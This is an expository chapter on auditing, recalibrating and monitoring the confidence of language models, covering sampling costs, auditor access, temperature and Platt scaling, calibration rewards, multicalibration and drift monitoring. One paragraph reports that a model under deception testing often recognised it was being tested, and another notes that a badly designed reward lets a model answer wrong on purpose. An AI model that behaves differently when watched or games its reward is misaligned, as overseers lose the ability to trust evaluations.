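If a safety classifier detects a request in a restricted area, Claude Fable's system can pass the conversation to a less capable model, which then writes the reply. In Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, that model was Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology and AI research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, went from the earlier Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

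Suppose the main model is right on 90 per cent of questions, the substitute is right on 65 per cent, and both state a confidence of 0.90. If the substitute answers 8 per cent of the questions, overall accuracy is 88 per cent and the system looks overconfident by two points. On science questions, where the substitute might answer 40 per cent, accuracy would be 80 per cent and the system would be overconfident by ten points. An audit with few science questions would miss most of this overconfidence.

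Artificial Analysis included the substitute model's answers in its scores. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. An audit of the product's calibration should start with the combined results, because they describe what customers receive. Separate results for each model would show where the errors come from, if the auditor can tell which model answered.

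### The price and noise of repeated samples

Sampling agreement works with text alone and takes hidden reasoning into account, because the model reasons afresh each time. Its drawbacks are noise and cost. If a model gives the same answer with a true probability of 0.8, the share of ten samples with that answer has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10}} = 0.13.$$

Sampling noise can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If every answer in an audit has a true agreement rate of 0.8, and 80 per cent of the answers are right, the model is calibrated. But with ten samples per question, all ten will agree with the answer on some questions by chance, and six or fewer will on others. Accuracy is 80 per cent in every group, so the reliability diagram is a flat line instead of a diagonal, and the ECE is 0.097. Labelling more questions would not help, because the error comes from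 estimating each confidence from only ten samples.

The distortion is smaller when true agreement varies. Suppose true agreement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that the answer is right. Among questions where $k$ of $m$ samples agree, the expected accuracy is $(k+1)/(m+2)$. With ten samples, unanimous answers are right only 92 per cent of the time, so they look overconfident by eight points, while answers with low agreement look underconfident.

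Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 2,000-token response, including reasoning, costs about 9 cents. The ECE column below applies to the calibrated model with evenly spread agreement, regardless of how many questions the auditor labels.

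| Samples per question | Standard error at 0.8 | ECE from noise alone | Cost for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.045 | $880 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.016 | $2,640 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.005 | $8,800 |

For a one-off audit, these amounts are small compared with the cost of expert labels. Repeated sampling is much harder to justify in daily use, where ten extra samples for each of a million answers would cost $880,000. Agents are also more expensive to sample. A task that uses 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $6, so ten runs of each of 240 tasks would cost $14,400. The auditor would need a separate copy of the agent's environment for each run, since an agent shouldn't send the same email or place the same order ten times.

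An auditor who measures agreement from $m$ samples can remove the effect of sampling noise from the Brier score without drawing more samples. If the samples are independent of the response being scored, the noise adds an average of $p(1-p)/m$ to the score, where $p$ is the true agreement. With ten samples and a true agreement of 0.8, that is 0.016. The auditor can estimate this amount for each question as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(m-1)$, where $\hat p$ is the measured agreement, and subtract the average from the score. But if the operator's own system uses the agreement of ten samples as its confidence, the noise is part of the product and the auditor should leave it in.

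The samples must also be generated with the deployed model's settings. One user in the GPT-5.2 thread suspects the API may silently ignore customers' randomness settings and exclude the least likely 2 per cent of tokens at each step. If so, agreement between samples drawn through the API would be slightly higher than under the model's full distribution, but the measurement would still be correct for users of that API.

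### How much access should an auditor have?

The reply on Google's forum gave no reason for withdrawing token probabilities, and OpenAI's error message states only that reasoning models don't support them. The companies most likely want to protect their models from being copied. A developer can train one model to imitate another, and a list of 20 probabilities at every position provides far more information for this than the single token that appears in the text. Visible reasoning would also help, because it shows how the model reached each answer.

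This is a good reason not to give every customer unlimited access, but a weak reason to refuse auditors, because a calibration audit may need a few thousand answers and a provider can limit the number of requests and check who is making them. Instead of the lists, an auditor could use one number per answer, such as the average token probability over the hidden reasoning and the reply. Rounding that number to two decimal places would change it by at most 0.005, and an imitator would learn little from it. In 2025, Google offered paying customers much more information than this.

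Providers already give some outsiders deeper access for purposes other than calibration audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model often recognized that it was being tested. An auditor could collect the answers for a calibration audit in three days and label them afterwards. But a pre-release version lacks the prompts, filters and later updates of the deployed product.

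With access to activations, an auditor could train probes to look for doubts that are missing from the model's text. Anthropic's investigators, who have this access, examined conversations flagged by the company's monitoring, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some, the activations appeared to represent a caveat as important even though it was missing from the reply. Providers have the strongest grounds for refusing this kind of access, because activations reveal more about how a model works than its output does. An auditor could instead send the provider a probe to run on its own machines and receive only the scores, but would have to trust the provider to run it correctly.

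Public authorities have more power than private auditors. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model, through an API or other means including source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. A hospital or bank that wants to know whether a model's answers are right 95 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence has no such right. It can ask for access in its contract, along with notice of model changes and a record of which model wrote each answer. The notice and the record would probably help its audit more than token probabilities. They would also take the provider little effort to supply and reveal nothing that an imitator could use.

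## Can miscalibration be corrected, and does the correction last?

Suppose a hospital finds that its model is right on only 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence. The hospital can correct the confidences without the provider's help by labelling some cases, measuring how accuracy varies with the model's raw confidence, and showing staff 80 per cent wherever the model gives 95. A developer with access to the model can instead train it to give better confidences. Either correction can fail when the questions, the prompt or the world changes.

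### Fitting a map from confidence to accuracy

Four recalibration methods are common. Two adjust the log-odds of a confidence, $\ell(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and convert the result back to a probability with the inverse function $\sigma$.

- **Histogram binning** sorts the labelled cases into bins and replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin: $g(c) = \text{acc}(B_m)$ for every $c$ in $B_m$.
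- **Isotonic regression** finds the function that minimizes $\sum_i (g(c_i) - y_i)^2$ and never falls as confidence rises. Where accuracy does fall, it merges the neighbouring groups.
- **Platt scaling** fits two numbers: $g(c) = \sigma(a\,\ell(c) + b)$.
- **Temperature scaling** fits one: $g(c) = \sigma(\ell(c)/T)$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards one half.

John Platt proposed the two-number version in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, and Zadrozny and Elkan introduced the binning and isotonic methods soon after.

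Temperature scaling can be applied to the thousand answers from the first section, whose confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55 have log-odds of 2.944, 1.386 and 0.201. A temperature of about 1.385 minimizes the logarithmic loss on their labels. Dividing 2.944 by 1.385 gives 2.126, and $\sigma(2.126) = 0.893$, so scaling lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.893.

| | First group | Second group | Third group | ECE |
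|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 | |
| Raw confidence | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.065 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.893 | 0.731 | 0.536 | 0.020 |
| Platt scaling | 0.893 | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.020 |
| Binning or isotonic regression | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration error but makes the third group's calibration slightly worse. That group was underconfident, and a single temperature can't raise some confidences and lower others on the same side of one half. The second parameter in Platt scaling barely helps here. If 75 of the hundred answers in the third group, at confidence 0.55, had been right, accuracy would have fallen from 0.75 in that group to 0.70 in the more confident second group. Isotonic regression would then have given both groups their combined accuracy of 0.71.

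Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard method in 2017. On their 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories, it cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. Their version divides the raw score $z_k$ of every class by the same temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It requires a probability for every class, which many language-model APIs don't return. The one-number version above needs only a single confidence, so an operator can apply it to one that the model writes in its reply.

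### Why the ranking does not improve

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a map that always rises with confidence leaves it unchanged. In the example, it is 0.685 in every row of the table. An operator who needs 95 per cent accuracy can't get it from any of these maps, because the best group is right only 90 per cent of the time.

After correction, the operator's threshold does reflect actual accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.8, the raw confidences put the second group on the borderline, while every corrected version puts it clearly below, which is correct because the group's accuracy is 0.70.

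Guo's version with many classes is a partial exception. It never changes which class comes first within a case, but it can change which of two cases has the higher top probability. At a temperature of 2, a case with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has its top probability reduced to 0.41, while a case with 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 has its top probability reduced only to 0.43.

A recalibrated score can also become nearly constant. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared five confidence signals on nine language models and four sets of factual questions. Platt scaling ranked in the top two on both Brier score and AUROC, yet its scores hardly differed between answers with different meanings. When asked the genre of the television series *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral gave answers that included drama, rap and reggae, and their scaled scores all lay between 0.57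 and 0.64. In another case, a wrong answer with an average token score of 0.07 got a scaled score of about 0.65. Scores this uniform are useful for estimating overall accuracy but do little to help an operator decide which answers to check first.

### Testing on fresh cases

Histogram binning always has an ECE of zero on the labels used to fit it if the auditor measures ECE with the same bins, so that score cannot show whether the correction works. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at an accuracy near 80 per cent, and an operator fits ten bins to 100 labels. Each bin's accuracy then misses the true rate by about ten percentage points on average, and the correction adds that error to a model that had none.

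A correction map with fewer parameters is less prone to overfitting. Guo and colleagues also fitted a map with about 10,000 parameters on 5,000 images, using the same 110-layer classifier. The classifier's ECE on new images was then 25.5 per cent, worse than with no correction.

An operator needs separate sets of labels for fitting a recalibration map and testing it. An operator who tries several maps and keeps the best needs a third set, because the best map's score on the second set is partly luck. With a few hundred labels, a map with one or two parameters is usually enough. Binning and isotonic regression are worth considering with thousands of labels, or when a model outputs only a few distinct confidence values.

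### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers pushes confidence up, so a natural remedy is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

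$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

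The point for correctness is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model could get the maximum score by giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic loss would bring that problem back. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right, given at 50 per cent confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong one at zero confidence would score 0. The model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. The squared error can't exceed 1, so it can't outweigh the point for being right.

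Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
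| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the model's ECE equals its error rate and its confidence is unrelated to correctness, as one would expect if it were certain of everything. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking, which recalibration can't do, with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing the reward, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

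On unfamiliar questions, though, the error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often still high in absolute terms. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other, so its confidences added up to more than 1.

### Rewarding agreement among right answers

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* leaves stated confidence out altogether. Its method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), changes how the model's answers spread over different meanings, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. For each training question, the model writes eight answers. If a share $s$ of the other seven agree with an answer, that answer earns

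$$r = \begin{cases} s & \text{if it is right,} \\ 1 - s & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The reward is therefore higher for right answers that agree with the others and for wrong answers that differ from them. Suppose five of eight answers are "Lyon", which is right, two are "Nantes" and one is "Paris". Each "Lyon" agrees with four of the other seven answers and gets 0.57. Each "Nantes" differs from six of the other seven and gets 0.86, and "Paris" differs from all seven and gets 1.

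On its own, this reward taught the model to give scattered wrong answers, and accuracy fell to about 3 per cent within 2,000 training examples. CSR therefore adds a full point for correctness and multiplies the agreement reward by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At the final weight, "Lyon" earns 1.69 and "Nantes" 1.03. Wrong answers can still earn more than the right one when only one of the eight answers is right and the other seven all differ. In that case, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one 1.2. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B reached 27 per cent accuracy on HotpotQA with CSR, compared with 31 per cent under the correctness reward alone.

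CSR calculates confidence as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the semantic entropy of 16 sampled answers. If the answers split evenly between two meanings, the confidence is 0.5. The figures below are averages over HotpotQA and three datasets that the models had not trained on.

| | Llama: ECE | AUROC | Qwen: ECE | AUROC | Mistral: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
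| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

The comparison with RLCR isn't quite like for like, because the RLCR results are based on one answer and its stated confidence, while the others use 16 samples and, for AUROC, count a question as right if at least half of the samples are. The evidence that CSR improves on the untrained models is stronger, since both use the same signal and the improvement held up under four other ways of measuring agreement. But the improvement was uneven, and Mistral's ECE on web-search questions fell only from 0.30 to 0.25. An operator would also have to pay for the extra samples on every question.

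### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Both methods transferred only partly to new questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from the training set. Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73.

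To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the answers:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not that option is right. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

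On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions from new specialities, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability did not carry over as well to questions unlike the training data.

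The difference matters most for errors that a model makes every time. On the medical test, Qwen's accuracy was near zero on many questions, but its trained confidence on them was far too high and never fell below 25 per cent, the accuracy of a random guess. Training of this kind thus gives an operator roughly what repeated sampling would, at a lower cost, and it likewise fails to detect shared misconceptions.

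The models were small and answered without reasoning, and a correlation doesn't measure calibration. The comparison before and after training also mixes two signals, a number the models wrote and the output of a probe. But the finding that trained confidence follows consistency on unfamiliar subjects doesn't depend on that comparison. This finding fits the results for RLCR, whose calibration was excellent on HotpotQA and mediocre elsewhere.

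A confidence estimate can also score well without depending on the answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model could get good results in the same way by learning which training subjects it finds hard, but only while users ask about those subjects.

### When the mix of questions changes

A fitted map stays correct only while accuracy at each raw confidence stays the same. That accuracy is an average over the kinds of question that receive the confidence:

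$$P(\text{correct} \mid c) = \sum_{k} P(\text{kind } k \mid c)\; P(\text{correct} \mid c, k).$$

Suppose a model reports 0.90 confidence both on simple questions, which it gets right 95 per cent of the time, and on complex ones, which it gets right 65 per cent of the time. The two kinds are equally common when the operator fits the calibration map, so the map turns 0.90 into 0.80.

| Share of complex questions | Accuracy | Overconfidence at 0.80 (corrected) | Overconfidence at 0.90 (raw) |
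|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

The model is unchanged in the lower two rows. If complex questions become rarer, the corrected confidence is nine points too low, and the raw confidence would have been almost exactly right.

The map fails because the model gives both kinds of question the same confidence. If it had given 0.95 to the simple ones and 0.65 to the complex ones, it would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two. Calibration therefore lasts better when the model's confidence distinguishes more accurately between kinds of question. The hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes too little with difficulty, makes calibration more fragile.

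### Opposite errors in two groups

The operator can get the same protection by fitting the map separately for simple and complex questions, if the system can tell them apart. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the idea to many groups that may overlap, such as questions in Hindi, questions about medicine and questions from new users. In its simplest form, it requires that for every group $G$ and every confidence value $v$,

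$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid c = v,\; x \in G\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

where $x$ is the question and $\alpha$ the largest gap the operator will accept. Combinations of a group and a value that are too rare to measure don't count.

Good overall calibration can hide large gaps between groups of questions. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports to six chatbots over fourteen days. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives average accuracies between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent for five of the BBC's regional services and 79.3 per cent for the Hindi service. The study measured accuracy and not confidence. But if an operator used the overall accuracy of about 88 per cent as the confidence for every answer, that confidence would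 be perfectly calibrated across all the questions, yet about nine points too high for the Hindi questions and two points too low for the rest.

The standard procedure looks for a group and a confidence value with a gap larger than $\alpha$, shifts the confidence of those cases by the size of the gap, and searches again. A shift can miscalibrate an overlapping group that was already corrected, so the procedure may have to return to that group. The procedure can't go on forever, because shifting a share $w$ of all cases by a gap $\delta$ lowers the Brier score by $w\delta^2$, and the Brier score can't fall below zero. The first shift for the Hindi questions, which make up a sixth of the total, would lower the score by 0.0014.

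Unlike a single order-preserving map, a separate map for each group can improve the ranking. It ranks the Hindi answers below the others, which matches their lower accuracy. This method needs enough labels in every group, and it is as prone to overfitting as any other map with many parameters. It also can't keep confidence calibrated for a group that the operator doesn't record, or for one whose own accuracy changes.

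### Reworded prompts

Rewording the request for confidence can also invalidate a calibration map, even if the questions stay the same. Xia and colleagues kept each model's answers fixed and asked for its confidence in seven ways, varying the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model chose a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". For one answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. This case was extreme, but stated confidence was more sensitive to wording than the other signals they tested. Platt-scaled scores moved much less, partly because the map had compressed them into a narrow range.

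In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models again for their confidence in the same answers and found smaller shifts, averaging 0.043 to 0.084. Confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used only 100 trivia questions.

An operator can also get more useful confidence scores by varying the wording of a question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of sampling GPT-3.5 six times on a trivia question. Using the same wording each time gave an AUROC of 0.790, and using six paraphrases once each gave 0.849. On a second set of questions, the gain was smaller, from 0.668 to 0.696. Cox and colleagues describe the result as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well the scores rank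 correct answers above incorrect ones, so an operator would still have to check whether the scores match the model's actual accuracy.

Spreading twelve samples over six paraphrases raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version. Post-training seems to have made the model more sensitive to wording as well as less calibrated. These models are old, and current ones may not show the same gain.

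### Answers that change from day to day

Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but the staff found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated figures or policies as current, and gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

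Full Fact's benchmark doesn't measure calibration because it didn't compare probabilities with outcomes, and its 22 questions are too few to estimate how common such changes are. The benchmark does show that correctness labels need dates. If a benefit rate changes in April, a model that keeps giving the old figure at 0.95 confidence is right in March and wrong in May. An auditor who reuses old labels would miss the change, so each audit needs new reference answers for questions about current facts.

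### Calibration drift in hospitals

Medicine has the longest record of how fixed prediction formulas perform over time. The logistic EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery using a formula fitted to patients from 1995. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, followed its predictions for 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

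| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Actual death rate in hospital | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Predicted risk rose because patients were getting older, but fewer of them died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only how well patients were ranked by risk would not have noticed a problem. By the end, a surgeon with average results would have seemed to lose fewer than half as many patients as predicted. Dividing every patient's predicted odds of death by about three would have brought the average prediction close to the actual death rate without changing the ranking.

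Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overestimate that risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. The choice of model can therefore slow the drift, although none of the seven avoided it.

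These formulas stayed the same while patients and treatment changed. A commercial language model's users and their questions also change, and its provider may replace the model itself, sometimes without notice. Calibration can therefore change suddenly as well as gradually.

### Monitoring after the correction

An operator who relies on corrected confidences needs to keep labeling new random samples of answers, including confident ones. Fifty labels a week would be enough to start. Statistics that need no labels, such as the average confidence or the share of questions in each language, can show where the traffic has changed and where extra labels would be most useful, but they can't show whether accuracy has changed.

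Repeating an ordinary significance test every week causes false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, a perfectly calibrated system has a 93 per cent chance of failing at least one of 52 weekly tests. A *sequential test* avoids this by keeping a running score that the auditor can check after every label. Let $p_0$ be the accuracy the system claims and $p_1$ a lower accuracy that the operator would want to know about. The score starts at 1, and after $n$ labels it is

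$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{y_i} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-y_i}.$$

For answers with a corrected confidence $p_0$ of 0.90 and an alarm level $p_1$ of 0.80, each wrong answer doubles the score and each right one multiplies it by 0.889. If the system is calibrated, the expected score stays the same after each answer, because 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that a calibrated system's score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor checks it. If accuracy is 80 per cent from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 75 labels on average. At 88 per cent accuracy the score tends to shrink, so a gap of two percentage points rarely sets off the alarm. An operator who wants to detect gaps that small has to set $p_1$ closer to $p_0$ and wait longer.

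This test reacts slowly if the system was calibrated for months before it got worse, because the score will have shrunk almost to zero by then. The usual remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test can then give a false alarm eventually, so it needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 labels apart on average, and a drop to 80 per cent takes about 140 labels to detect, or just under three weeks at fifty labels a week. The operator should run separate tests for important groups and for underconfidence, since opposite errors would otherwise cancel, and raise the thresholds to allow for the number of tests.

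After an alarm, the operator has to decide how many weeks of old labels to use for the new map. Suppose accuracy at some confidence falls by a quarter of a point a week and the operator collects fifty labels a week at that confidence. A map fitted to the last four weeks has a standard error of 2.8 points and overstates current accuracy by half a point. One fitted to the last year has a standard error of 0.8 points but overstates current accuracy by 6.5 points. Using about ten weeks of labels gives the smallest total error. The best period is shorter if accuracy falls faster or the operator collects more labels each week.

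Operators should run a new audit as soon as they know of a change to the system. Before switching to a new model, prompt or way of asking for confidence, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on a few hundred recent questions, label both sets of answers, and fit and test a new map for the new version. Labels for the old answers can't be reused where the new version answers differently. The operator should store each map with the model version, the full prompt and the dates of its labels, so that nobody applies it to a system it wasn't fitted to.
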